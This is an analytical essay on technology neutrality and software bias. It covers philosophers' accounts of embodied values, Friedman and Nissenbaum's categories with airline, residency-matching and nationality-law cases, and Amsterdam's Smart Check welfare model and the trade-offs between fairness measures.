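Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function laden with that value effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Applying this test does not require knowing what the designers were thinking. Miller discusses a phone that reportedly makes selfies more attractive by blurring wrinkles. If some of the circuits in its processor had no other use, the chip would embody social and aesthetic values.

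The condition about other justifications makes this test hard to pass. The dividers on city benches, for example, also give an elderly person something to push against when standing up. A designer with a bad motive could avoid Miller's verdict by finding a second, respectable use for the feature. The popularity list clearly fails the test, because convenience is a reasonable justification for it. But Miller offers his principle only as a sufficient condition, so failing the test does not show that the list is neutral.

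Heyndels takes a broader view of functions and draws two distinctions. The first is between system and aetiological functions. A *system function* is a contribution to what a larger system can do, as a battery contributes to a car's ability to carry people. An *aetiological function* explains why a thing exists or continues to exist. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and light switches exist because people wanted to control lights. The second distinction is between intended and unintended functions, and it applies to both kinds. A football shirt may strengthen ties between supporters although nobody planned it. Intended functions can also come from users rather than designers. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite to kill people, but its use for killing helps to explain why people went on making it.

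Heyndels concludes that artefacts can be value-laden through their intended functions and through harmful functions that nobody intended. This view avoids Klenk's objection about change, since an artefact can acquire functions long after it was designed. It also covers cases like the popularity list, if burying late proposals is one of the list's functions rather than merely an effect.

Burying late proposals would be an aetiological function if it helped explain why the city keeps the list, perhaps because groups that post early benefit from it and resist any change. Nothing in the example suggests this. It is easier to call it a system function, since pushing proposals down the page is part of how the platform reduces 600 options to a number people can read. But almost any effect contributes to some larger system, and Heyndels notes that philosophers often find theories of system functions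 too inclusive. His account then has the same difficulty as Klenk's.

These accounts are harder to apply when nobody wrote the sorting rule. Suppose the city replaces its list with a machine-learning system that predicts which proposals each visitor will open. Its developers choose the data and the goal, but the training process sets the numbers that determine the ranking, and the system may come to rank proposals in fluent, official-sounding prose higher even though nobody intended it. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than older combinations of people and technology, and harder to control, because they learn and evolve. If embodied values depend on design, a system that keeps learning might also lose a value its designers built in. Miller's test is also hard to apply, since a learned feature may have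 no justification except that it improved the predictions. Klenk's account is the easiest to apply, because the city can test what the ranking makes likely without knowing how it arose.

### Technology as a mediator

Verbeek argues in his mediation theory that the moral importance of technology lies in the relation between people and things. He calls an artefact "morally charged" if its use helps shape how people perceive their situation and what they decide to do. He argues that moral decisions are joint products of people and the technologies they use, and denies that artefacts are moral agents by themselves.

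His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan measures signs of health, such as the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, and so presents the unborn child as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, it also presents some congenital diseases as suffering that the parents could prevent. The parents still decide, but once such tests exist, declining one is also a decision they may have to answer for.

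Miller worries that this kind of analysis depends on subjective experience. Verbeek has written that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like "a heavy broomstick". The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, compared carrying it to becoming a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept doing so. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how anyone who has never carried a gun could judge. He intends this as friendly criticism and offers his own methods as a supplement to Verbeek's.

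The worry applies more to the gun than to the scan. Parents may feel very differently about prenatal tests, but all of them now have a choice that earlier parents did not. Both sorts of claim can be made about the popularity list. It may lead visitors to think the top twenty proposals are what the city wants, and lead the cleaner to think nobody wants a late bus. Those are claims about experience, which may well differ between visitors, but the late bus is 600 places down the list for everyone.

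### Changing the cost of an option

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, makes a more modest argument that does not require artefacts to contain values. He defines neutrality by consequences, so that in his version of the thesis an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if someone deserves condemnation merely for having it, which excludes common failings such as impatience.

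Morrow argues that technology changes behaviour by changing what people must give up for each option, including time and effort. Suppose Iris lives three hours each way from New York and can see either a Broadway show or a local production. Let *B* and *L* be the values to her of the Broadway and local shows, and *c* the value she loses for each hour of travel. She goes to Broadway only if *B* − 6*c* is greater than *L*. If a new train cuts the journey to one hour each way, she goes if *B* − 2*c* is greater than *L*. With *B* at 10, *L* at 6 and *c* at 1, the train raises the value of Broadway after travel from 4 to 8, so she switches, even though her preferences are the same and the train has not forced her to do anything.

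Technology that makes something easier can leave decent people worse off. Industrial fishing equipment makes it worthwhile for each crew to catch more, until together they exhaust the fishery. A crew that held back alone would lose income without saving the fish. Television makes an evening's entertainment so easy to get that people give up things they would have valued more in the long run, such as learning an instrument. Morrow considers the objection that selfishness and impatience are vices after all. He replies that morality does not demand constant sacrifice, and that a thesis that holds only in a world of saints is unimportant.

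In his essay for the IEET, Danaher accepts much of this but thinks that a fisherman who knowingly contributes to overfishing deserves some blame. He also points out that technology can push people towards good outcomes. Cheaper monitoring, for instance, makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.

Visitors to the budgeting site are in a similar position to the fishing crews. The list makes the top twenty proposals easy to read, while finding a good one among the rest could take an evening. Residents might all gain if more people searched, but only the searchers would give up their time. Most visitors are blameless, but together they keep the late bus proposal low on the list, where few people see it.

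The list might still be neutral under a literal reading of Morrow's definition, because visitors do not know what they are missing and harm done in ignorance does not count against neutrality. Danaher complains that this clause makes neutrality too easy to establish, and suggests that it should cover only *blameworthy* ignorance. The list supports his complaint. Visitors do not know about the late bus largely because of how the site orders proposals, so it would be odd to attribute the result to their ignorance instead of to the design.

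Morrow also discusses an online service that tells voters about political candidates. If the information takes time and expertise to understand, well-funded interest groups will use it and the average voter won't. If it is easy to understand, some ordinary voters will use it too. Even with the same content, the two versions would give power to different people.

### What a platform designer needs

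Whether the team's values influenced the popularity list matters mainly for how much we blame them. If emails showed that they chose it to keep newcomers out, we would judge their conduct much more harshly. But the list would put the cleaner's proposal at the same disadvantage even if they had meant well.

Critics of neutrality disagree about whether the list *embodies* unfairness. Klenk can say that it does, Kroes and van de Poel's conditions do not support that claim, and Miller's principle leaves the question open. They could all agree about what happens to the late bus, and a designer can act on that.

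Even if Pitt is right that no artefact embodies a value, designers have the same kind of reason to change the list as to change a registration form that shuts out residents without smartphones. They can foresee that the list will make it much harder for late proposals to attract support, and they could easily prevent this, for example by closing submissions before approvals begin. A duty of reasonable care therefore requires them to make the change or have a good reason not to. Although Kroes and van de Poel link embodied values to intentions, they similarly hold that designers are responsible for trying to anticipate how people will use an artefact and how this will affect the values people realise with it.

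Such a duty of care leaves designers to weigh harms against benefits. Miller thought this too weak a restraint on building gas chambers, but it seems right for a sorting rule. The list helps visitors, and the duty requires reasonable precautions without forbidding everything that has a bad effect.

Morrow warns that inventors can rarely predict the long-term effects of their work, and that punishing them for harm they could not foresee would discourage invention. He therefore denies that rejecting neutrality automatically makes inventors liable. This limits designers' duty to effects they could reasonably foresee or discover. A platform team can discover a good deal by comparing two versions of a page, and it can change the worse one while the site is running. Morrow also thinks designers can often predict which of several designs will have the best effects, even when the technology's long-term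 consequences are unclear.

It is hard to hold the visitors responsible, though they were free to scroll, because they did nothing wrong by reading what was in front of them and could not have known which proposals they were missing. The designers could have foreseen how the list would affect late proposals.

The claim about likelier outcomes is enough to support this duty, but it doesn't provide a standard for deciding which outcomes are unfair. Every way of ordering the list favours some proposals. Putting the newest first would push early ones down the list, and a random order would make popular ones harder to find. Designers can't have a duty to avoid all such effects, only those that wrong somebody. The embodiment claim wouldn't provide the standard either, since anyone who says the list embodies unfairness has already judged its treatment of latecomers unfair.

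## Bias in software and its three sources

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) defines bias as systematic and unfair discrimination. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Friedman and Nissenbaum use "bias" only for slants that treat people unfairly, whereas statisticians use it for consistent errors of many kinds, and in ordinary speech it can mean any slant, such as a shopper's habit of avoiding bruised fruit.

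One of their examples is software that advises a lender. The software discriminates on reasonable grounds if it marks down applicants who have often failed to pay their bills, but it is biased if it marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone will repay.

Unfair treatment counts as bias only if it is systematic. Suppose a random glitch corrupts one applicant's credit record, and she happens to have an ethnic surname. The result is unfair to her, but the software is unreliable rather than biased, because people with such surnames are no more likely than others to be affected by the next glitch.

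A systematic error doesn't count as bias either, unless it is unfair. In the 1991 Gulf War, the software of the US Patriot missile system predicted the position of incoming Iraqi missiles less accurately the longer it ran. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans at Dhahran to this error, but they do not call it bias, because it was not unfair. Their definition does not depend on how much harm an error does, so even a slightly slanted list can count as bias.

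### Where bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. *Pre-existing bias* comes from outside the system and usually predates it. It may come from an individual with real influence over the design, such as a client who writes his racial prejudice into the specification for loan software. It may also come from society at large, as when common assumptions about children lead a company to make educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls. According to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020), people mostly introduce such biases unconsciously.

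*Technical bias* comes from technical limits or decisions, and Friedman and Nissenbaum list four kinds:

- Limits of the equipment. If a database for matching organ donors shows possible recipients one screen at a time, the people on the first screen have an advantage.
- Algorithms used out of context. A rule may be fair in one setting and unfair in another, such as a rule that clears aircraft for take-off in alphabetical order of airline.
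- Faulty random numbers. A lottery for a scarce drug might keep favouring people near the end of the database.
- Forcing human judgement into a form that a computer can process. A program that advises defendants on plea bargains might treat the law as if it left no room for interpretation.

Alphabetical order caused this kind of trouble in 2020, when Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes and then took too long to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons (Stinson, 2022, *Fuck the Algorithm*).

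*Emergent bias* appears only when people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished. The software may become outdated, as with a medical program that lacks recent discoveries about AIDS. Or the users may have different skills or values from those the designers expected. For example, a bank may put a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where few people can read. Similarly, a mathematics game that rewards competition will be less suitable for pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

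### Airline reservations

In the 1980s, American travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned, including American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Those two systems handled 70% of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors. Until the government intervened in 1984, the systems could list their owners' flights first.

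Friedman and Nissenbaum were interested in a less obvious bias. Sabre and Apollo favoured "on-line" journeys, in which the passenger stays with one airline throughout. If a traveller flew from Phoenix to New York with American and then on to London, the system would rank American's flight to London above a British airline's, though she would have to change planes and clear customs either way. The rule did not name any airline, but it put foreign airlines at a disadvantage because they flew few routes inside the United States. It also disadvantaged domestic airlines with no international flights.

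The display made the ranking more important. Friedman and Nissenbaum report that each screen showed only two to five options and that agents booked 90% of tickets from the first screen. That figure alone doesn't prove that position mattered, since a good ranking would also put the best flights on the first screen. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) concluded that the top flight was often the best one, but that agents also booked it more often just because it was at the top.

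The size of the effect is uncertain. A 1983 analysis for United found that United's airline revenues would rise by 13% if a travel agency used Apollo instead of a rival system. United later argued that only about half of this increase came from extra ticket sales, and the GAO thought the evidence was insufficient for a reliable estimate.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board banned reservation systems from ranking flights by airline. The airlines that owned the systems could still choose what the Department of Transportation called "facially-neutral" criteria that favored their own flights. American, for example, wanted other systems to give less weight to total journey time, and its internal documents showed that this criterion tended to push its flights down the list. At Denver, Frontier Airlines flew jets in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops under United's code. United's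 system, Apollo, treated a connection from the commuter airline to United as staying with one airline, but a connection from Frontier to United as changing airlines. Frontier complained that, as a result, its connections appeared so far down the list that many agents never learned of them.

Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine that a group of purely domestic airlines had built the system for themselves, so that the same preference treated none of them unfairly. If foreign airlines had joined later, the preference would have begun to harm them, and the bias would have been emergent.

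### Matching doctors to hospitals

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns new doctors in the United States to their first hospital jobs. Applicants rank hospital programmes, the programmes rank applicants, and an algorithm looks for a *stable* match. A match is stable if no applicant and programme both prefer each other to what they got.

Friedman and Nissenbaum use a case with two students and two programmes to show how the algorithm could favour hospitals. Suppose Ana and Ben apply to Northside and Southside, which have one place each:

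| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Northside | Southside |
| Ben | Southside | Northside |
| Northside | Ben | Ana |
| Southside | Ana | Ben |

If the programmes make the offers, Northside starts with Ben and Southside with Ana. Each student holds their only offer, so the procedure stops. Both programmes get their first choice and both students get their second.

If the students apply instead, Ana starts with Northside and Ben with Southside. Each programme has one place and only one applicant, so it keeps that applicant. Both students get their first choice and both programmes get their second. Both matches are stable. In the match that suits the programmes, Ana would like to move to Northside, but Northside would rather keep Ben.

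When the programmes make the offers, Ana can also gain by hiding her second choice. Suppose she lists only Northside. She rejects Southside's offer, so Southside makes an offer to Ben, who prefers it and gives up Northside's offer. Northside then makes its offer to Ana. But if Northside had not ranked her, she would have been left without a job. When students make the applications, no student can gain by misreporting her preferences, at least in simple markets like this one.

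Until 1997 the NRMP did most of its matching with programmes proposing to applicants. After student groups protested, it asked two specialists to study having applicants propose instead. In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) re-ran the match using the real rankings from five years, each with more than 20,000 applicants. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants would have received a different job if applicants had proposed, and most of those would have preferred the new job. The effect is small mainly because applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews. In simulations with over 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 jobs at random, the choice of who proposes also affected fewer than 1 in 1,000.

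If nothing justifies favouring hospitals, the old procedure still fits the definition of bias, which sets no minimum number of victims. But it affected perhaps twenty people a year, and the example of Ana and Ben could not have shown how small that number was. The NRMP switched anyway and completed the first match with the new algorithm in March 1998, according to Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*.

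The treatment of married couples is a clearer case of emergent bias. When the match began in the early 1950s, few women went to medical school and few couples were looking for jobs together. Each applicant ranked programmes separately, so the algorithm could send a husband to Boston and his wife to Seattle. As more women became doctors, the same procedure put more couples at a disadvantage. In the early 1980s the NRMP began to let couples rank pairs of jobs, and Friedman and Nissenbaum praise it for responding.

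This repair created mathematical problems. Roth and Peranson explain that once couples take part, a stable match may not exist, and no algorithm can guarantee applicants that honest ranking is their best strategy. In practice, the NRMP had found a stable match every year since at least the mid-1970s. The NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026) reports that 1,258 couples took part this year, with a match rate of 93.0%. The match rate doesn't measure how far down their lists the couples had to go, so we can't tell from it whether they still do worse than single applicants.

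Rural hospitals have also complained that they fill fewer of their places than urban ones. Friedman and Nissenbaum are reluctant to call this bias because the result reflects what students and hospitals want. They think it reasonable for such preferences to decide who works where, but accept that others may disagree.

Matching theory gives them some support. In simple markets, the same places stay empty in every stable match, so letting the other side make the offers would not help a rural hospital. Filling its places would mean sending doctors there when they and another hospital would rather be matched with each other. Some British regions tried algorithms that produced unstable matches, and most abandoned them.

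But Friedman and Nissenbaum's defence covers only the people who submit rankings. Rural patients submit none, and they may have to travel a long way to see a doctor. Whether the outcome is unfair to them is a question of health policy that would remain even if every applicant and hospital were content.

### The British Nationality Act program

In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program that could work out whether someone was a British citizen. Under the Act, a woman was the mother of any child she bore, but a man was the father only of his legitimate children. An unmarried British woman's child was therefore British even if the father was foreign, but an unmarried British man's child was British only if the mother was British or settled in Britain.

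A program that applied these rules correctly would discriminate against the children of unmarried British fathers. Friedman and Nissenbaum count this as pre-existing bias, and testing would not have exposed it as a bug. The programmers couldn't have repaired it, because a program with fairer rules would have classed some people as citizens who were not citizens in law. Only Parliament could remove the bias, and it did so for children born from July 2006.

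The designers had some control over who used the program and what warnings came with it. Friedman and Nissenbaum point out that advisers without legal training might rely on a program meant for experts and miss options that the Act does not cover. This would be emergent bias, because the people they advised would be worse off than people who could afford a lawyer.

### Three ways to bias a budgeting site

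The city in the running example could run into all three kinds of bias. The following cases are invented. A city by-law lets only registered associations propose projects costing more than €50,000, because officials have always dealt with associations. Recent migrants rarely belong to one, so most of them can't propose large projects. The site enforces the by-law as written and so inherits a pre-existing bias.

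The ballot page is supposed to show projects in random order. The programmers shuffle them with a faulty shortcut that tends to leave each project near where it started. The database stores projects in order of submission, so late ones still usually appear near the bottom, which is a technical bias.

The proposal form asks for a 500-word justification and an itemised budget. It worked well in a pilot in the university district, where most people write similar documents at work. When the city opens the form to every district, many residents who left school early give up halfway. The form has not changed, but it now has users its designers did not plan for, so the bias is emergent.

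The popularity list that hid the late bus probably shows a technical bias too, of the kind that comes from using an algorithm out of context. Recommendation systems have a similar difficulty, which engineers call the "cold-start problem". Stinson explains that a system that recommends what similar users liked can't recommend something nobody has seen yet.

### Who decides what is unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition depends on the words "unreasonable or inappropriate", but they offer no general theory of what those words cover. Calling a system biased in their sense therefore requires a judgment about what is fair.

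The airline case shows how much can depend on that view. In 1992 US regulators considered banning the preference for single-airline journeys and decided against it. Travellers generally liked to stay with one airline, so the preference partly served them, although it might exaggerate how much they cared and it seemed to hurt smaller airlines. In 1997 the Department of Transportation required every system to offer at least one display without the preference. The facts had changed somewhat, since every system already had such a display in 1992. But regulators also had to judge how much harm to competitors was acceptable for travellers' convenience, which they could not have learned by inspecting the software.

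The definition still has content, because a critic who applies it has to say who loses what, compared with whom, and on what grounds. People can then argue about the grounds. Numerical measures of fairness make some of these judgements explicit, but somebody still has to choose the measure.

### Algorithms or systems in use?

Friedman and Nissenbaum treat bias as a property of a system in use, not of code alone. Stinson's examples mostly fit this view. She once supervised an examination in a hall where almost all of the roughly 80 students whose surnames began with Z were Asian. Alphabetical order had sorted them by race, as it did in Toronto, but this did not disadvantage them, because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

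Stinson argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, in reply to AI researchers who blame only the data or the people. One of her examples is *k*-means, a standard method that divides data points into a chosen number of clusters, *k*, by keeping the total distance between points and their cluster centres small. Suppose *k* is two, and the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. The method may put both centres inside the large group and leave the small group far from either. This can happen with artificial data, so prejudice in the data cannot be the cause.

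Friedman and Nissenbaum could accept the example and still deny that anyone has suffered bias, because artificial data points cannot be wronged. The unfairness begins when the points stand for people and something they need depends on the clusters. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules *for a particular task* and agrees that the same rules may be fair for one task and unfair for another. Her argument still matters to designers because it means that collecting better data will not always help.

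### When the sources run together

Stinson's other complaint is that the three sources overlap. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove, so that a city could repair its roads more fairly. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. This could be called pre-existing bias, because the inequality was already there, technical bias, because the app needed certain phones, or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who could use it.

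Systems that learn from data make the overlap worse. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) applies the three sources to machine learning. It locates technical bias in how developers measure things, which models they choose, what they use as the "right answer" in training, and which errors they try hardest to avoid. It links emergent bias to feedback. Software that predicts crime, for example, often learns from arrest records. Those records reflect where police already patrol, which is a pre-existing bias, and using arrests as a measure of crime is a technical decision. The software then directs more police to the same streets, where they make more arrests, which are added to the data.

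In 2020, when Britain cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, a statistical model adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not award it to anyone there. Stinson blames the model for tying each pupil's grade too closely to the school's past results. She does not fault the data, which covered every school, or the basic idea of using past results to correct generous marking. But those results also reflected class differences between schools, so it seems arbitrary to insist that the bias was purely technical.

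Stinson proposes asking separately who is responsible for a bias and where in the system it occurs. Data can be faulty even if the people who collected it were careful, and programmers with good intentions can still produce a biased model. Stinson's approach is better than the 1996 categories for assigning blame, but the categories remain useful for finding problems, because a designer can look for all three without deciding which one a fault belongs to. Dobbe and colleagues, like Simon and colleagues, complain that researchers on fairness in machine learning have concentrated on pre-existing bias in data and neglected the other two categories.

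### When the client wants the bias

Unlike the employers discussed so far, the owners of the airline systems did not want to remove the bias in them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) reports that American's employees called their work on the ranking of flights "screen science". When Congress questioned the company's president, Robert Crandall, he testified that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created Sabre.

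Friedman and Nissenbaum ask whether a designer in this position should speak out or build what the client wants, and say there is no quick answer. But they think a designer can't take an effective stand without support from the profession. An engineer who refuses to build an unsafe system can appeal to standards her colleagues share. They want freedom from bias to join safety, reliability and efficiency among the criteria for a good system, so that a designer who objects to a slanted ranking is defending the quality of her work, not just a private opinion. Simon and colleagues place this early work within value-sensitive design.

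That is sensible but incomplete. A professional standard helps little if the client can hire someone else, and at American the employees seem to have been proud of their screen science. Regulation changed the displays. The 1984 rules banned rankings by airline and required the owners to tell anyone who asked which criteria their systems used and how much weight each one had. The owners later turned to neutral-looking criteria, so a designer should expect that a client who wants a bias will probably not ask for it by name. She has to check who gains from a rule as well as its wording.

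The US rules against biased displays lapsed on 31 July 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* gives as the main reason that American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the old motive for bias. The department recognised that a system might still sell better positions to airlines. The European Union kept its own code, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace it with rules for sellers of air, rail, road and water travel, except small and medium-sized firms. The sellers covered would have to rank results by a mandatory list of criteria and could not favour their own services.

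A city that commissions a budgeting site also has its own interests. If the mayor's office asks the programmers to rank projects partly by "alignment with the municipal strategy", they may find that this puts the mayor's favourite projects at the top. They could reasonably refuse to build the ranking unless the city publishes the criterion and its weight, so that residents can see the preference and object to it.

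## Choosing a measure of fairness: Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

A city that wants to keep bias out of its software needs a way to measure it. Amsterdam had to choose a measure when it built Smart Check, a machine-learning model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in the first version and corrected it. When it then tried the model on live applications, it was biased in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

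When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late while they do so. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to replace the caseworker's first screening with an algorithm, Smart Check, in order to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

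Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Building the model

Smart Check gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. None of them was a protected trait such as gender or nationality. The city also left out postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score.

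The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of a journalistic investigation with access to the code, describes two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The labels also depended on judgement, as the city admitted. If caseworkers had been too quick to call a foreigner's application suspicious, the model would have learned to do the same.

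The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

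So the model still treated nationalities differently, even though it did not use nationality as an input. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, explains how this happens with the example of an invented school that stops using nationality to select pupils but still rejects foreigners because it uses postcodes. Smart Check did not use postcodes either, so some of its 15 features were presumably acting as proxies for nationality.

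The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Four ways to measure the same model

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, depending on who is counted. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model. The rounded counts below use its percentages to show what those measures imply for 1,000 applicants from each group.

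| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and needed investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but did not need it | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but needed investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and did not need it | 393 | 226 |

The *flag rate* is the share of all applicants whom the model flags. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating. The *false positive share* is the share of all applicants whom the model flags wrongly. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of applicants who did not need investigating whom the model flags anyway. The last three have the same numerator, the number of wrongly flagged applicants, and differ only in the denominator.

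| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 346 of 1,000 (34.58%) | 531 of 1,000 (53.04%) | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 137 of 346 (39.60%) | 177 of 531 (33.33%) | Dutch |
| False positive share | 137 of 1,000 (13.70%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.68%) | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 137 of 530 (25.86%) | 177 of 403 (43.88%) | Non-Dutch |

Both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could rightly complain about the model. When nothing was wrong with an application, the model was much more likely to flag it if the applicant was not Dutch. But it flagged Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, since a larger share of those flags were wrong.

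Lighthouse Reports does not say which cases these figures describe. The city ran the model on its training and test data, on the applications from 2021–22 and on those from the later pilot. The counts imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, which suggests the training and test data, where more than half of the cases had that label. But the gap in false positive share, 29%, is very close to the 30% that Lighthouse Reports gives for the applications from 2021–22. In either case, 47% and 60% are not reliable estimates of how many people in Amsterdam submit faulty applications.

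### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be the share of a group that really needs investigating, and let the *true positive rate* (TPR) be the share of those people whom the model flags. In a group of *N* people, the model then makes TPR × *p* × *N* right flags and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* wrong ones. By the definition of the false discovery rate, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right flags is FDR/(1 − FDR). So

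FPR × (1 − *p*) = TPR × *p* × FDR/(1 − FDR)

and dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

For the Dutch applicants, *p* is 0.47, the FDR is 0.396 and the TPR is 209/470, or 0.444. The formula gives an FPR of about 0.26, as in the table.

Suppose the city had achieved the same FDR and TPR for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Their *p* would still be 0.60, and the formula would give an FPR of about 0.43. Among people with faultless applications, non-Dutch applicants would be far more likely to face an investigation than Dutch ones, even though the model was equally good at finding problems in both groups and its flags were equally reliable.

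This is an instance of a general result. Suppose *p* differs between two groups and a model flags some people rightly and some wrongly. The groups cannot then have equal false discovery rates (FDR), equal rates of flagging people who do not need investigating (FPR) and equal rates of missing people who do (1 − TPR) all at once. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would avoid this conflict, because its FDR and FPR would be zero in every group.

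The result rules out complete equality, but it still allows a designer to narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result on this point. Suppose better data allowed the model to flag 400 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 260 rightly and 140 wrongly, while nothing changed for anyone else. All four gaps in the table would shrink, as would the gap in TPR. Three more Dutch applicants per thousand would face a needless investigation, but the model would correctly flag 51 more.

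### Why Amsterdam chose the false positive share

The city's handbook includes a decision tree for choosing a measure, taken from a University of Chicago toolkit. The choice depends on whether a system helps people or could hurt them. If it provides help, the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs it. If it could hurt people, as an investigation can, developers should compare wrong flags across groups. They then have to decide whether to measure these as a share of everyone in the group, of the people flagged, or of the people who did nothing wrong.

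Amsterdam used the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged for investigation divided by everyone in the group. It chose this measure because investigations harm people who have given no cause for one, and officials wanted each group to bear that burden in proportion to its size. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mostly about the model's efficiency and too little about the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

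There may also have been a practical reason. According to the handbook, calculating the false positive share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. To calculate the FPR, the city would also have needed to know how many of the people it did *not* flag had sound applications, and in the first test experts had re-investigated only the flagged applications.

But wrongly flagging the same share of each group does not protect innocent applicants equally. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group. Using the same values of *p*, 53% of Dutch applicants and only 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, and all the wrong flags would fall on them. The FPR would therefore be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. An honest applicant would still be worse off for belonging to a group in which more applications had problems, which seems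 a more serious complaint than an uneven burden on the group as a whole. The city's measure was reasonable for comparing groups, but it was not the best way to protect innocent individuals.

All the measures except the flag rate also depend on the labels being right. If caseworkers labelled sound applications from non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, some of the 354 "right" flags in the table were wrong, and the actual false positive share for this group was higher than 17.68%. The handbook's tree directs developers who don't trust their labels to a different approach, *counterfactual fairness*, which tests whether the decision would have changed if the person had been, say, of another nationality. According to the handbook, people rarely agree on the causal assumptions this needs. Comparing flag rates doesn't require labels, but equal flag rates are a sensible goal only if the groups need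 investigating equally often, or if the city has decided to act as though they do.

### Reweighting the data

The city tried to close the gap by *reweighting* its training data. A model learns by reducing its errors on past cases, and a case with a weight of two counts as much as two cases with a weight of one. The city lowered the weights of non-Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and raised the weights of those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Features that tended to go with a non-Western nationality then counted less toward flagging an application.

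This worked by the city's chosen measure, as the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially.

The city had corrected only for nationality. The model remained as likely as before to wrongly flag men, and its bias against full-time parents increased. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that correcting for this might still leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each correction requires someone to think of the group first, and smaller groups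 have fewer cases to test.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. In its own accounts, the city dates the start of the pilot to April.

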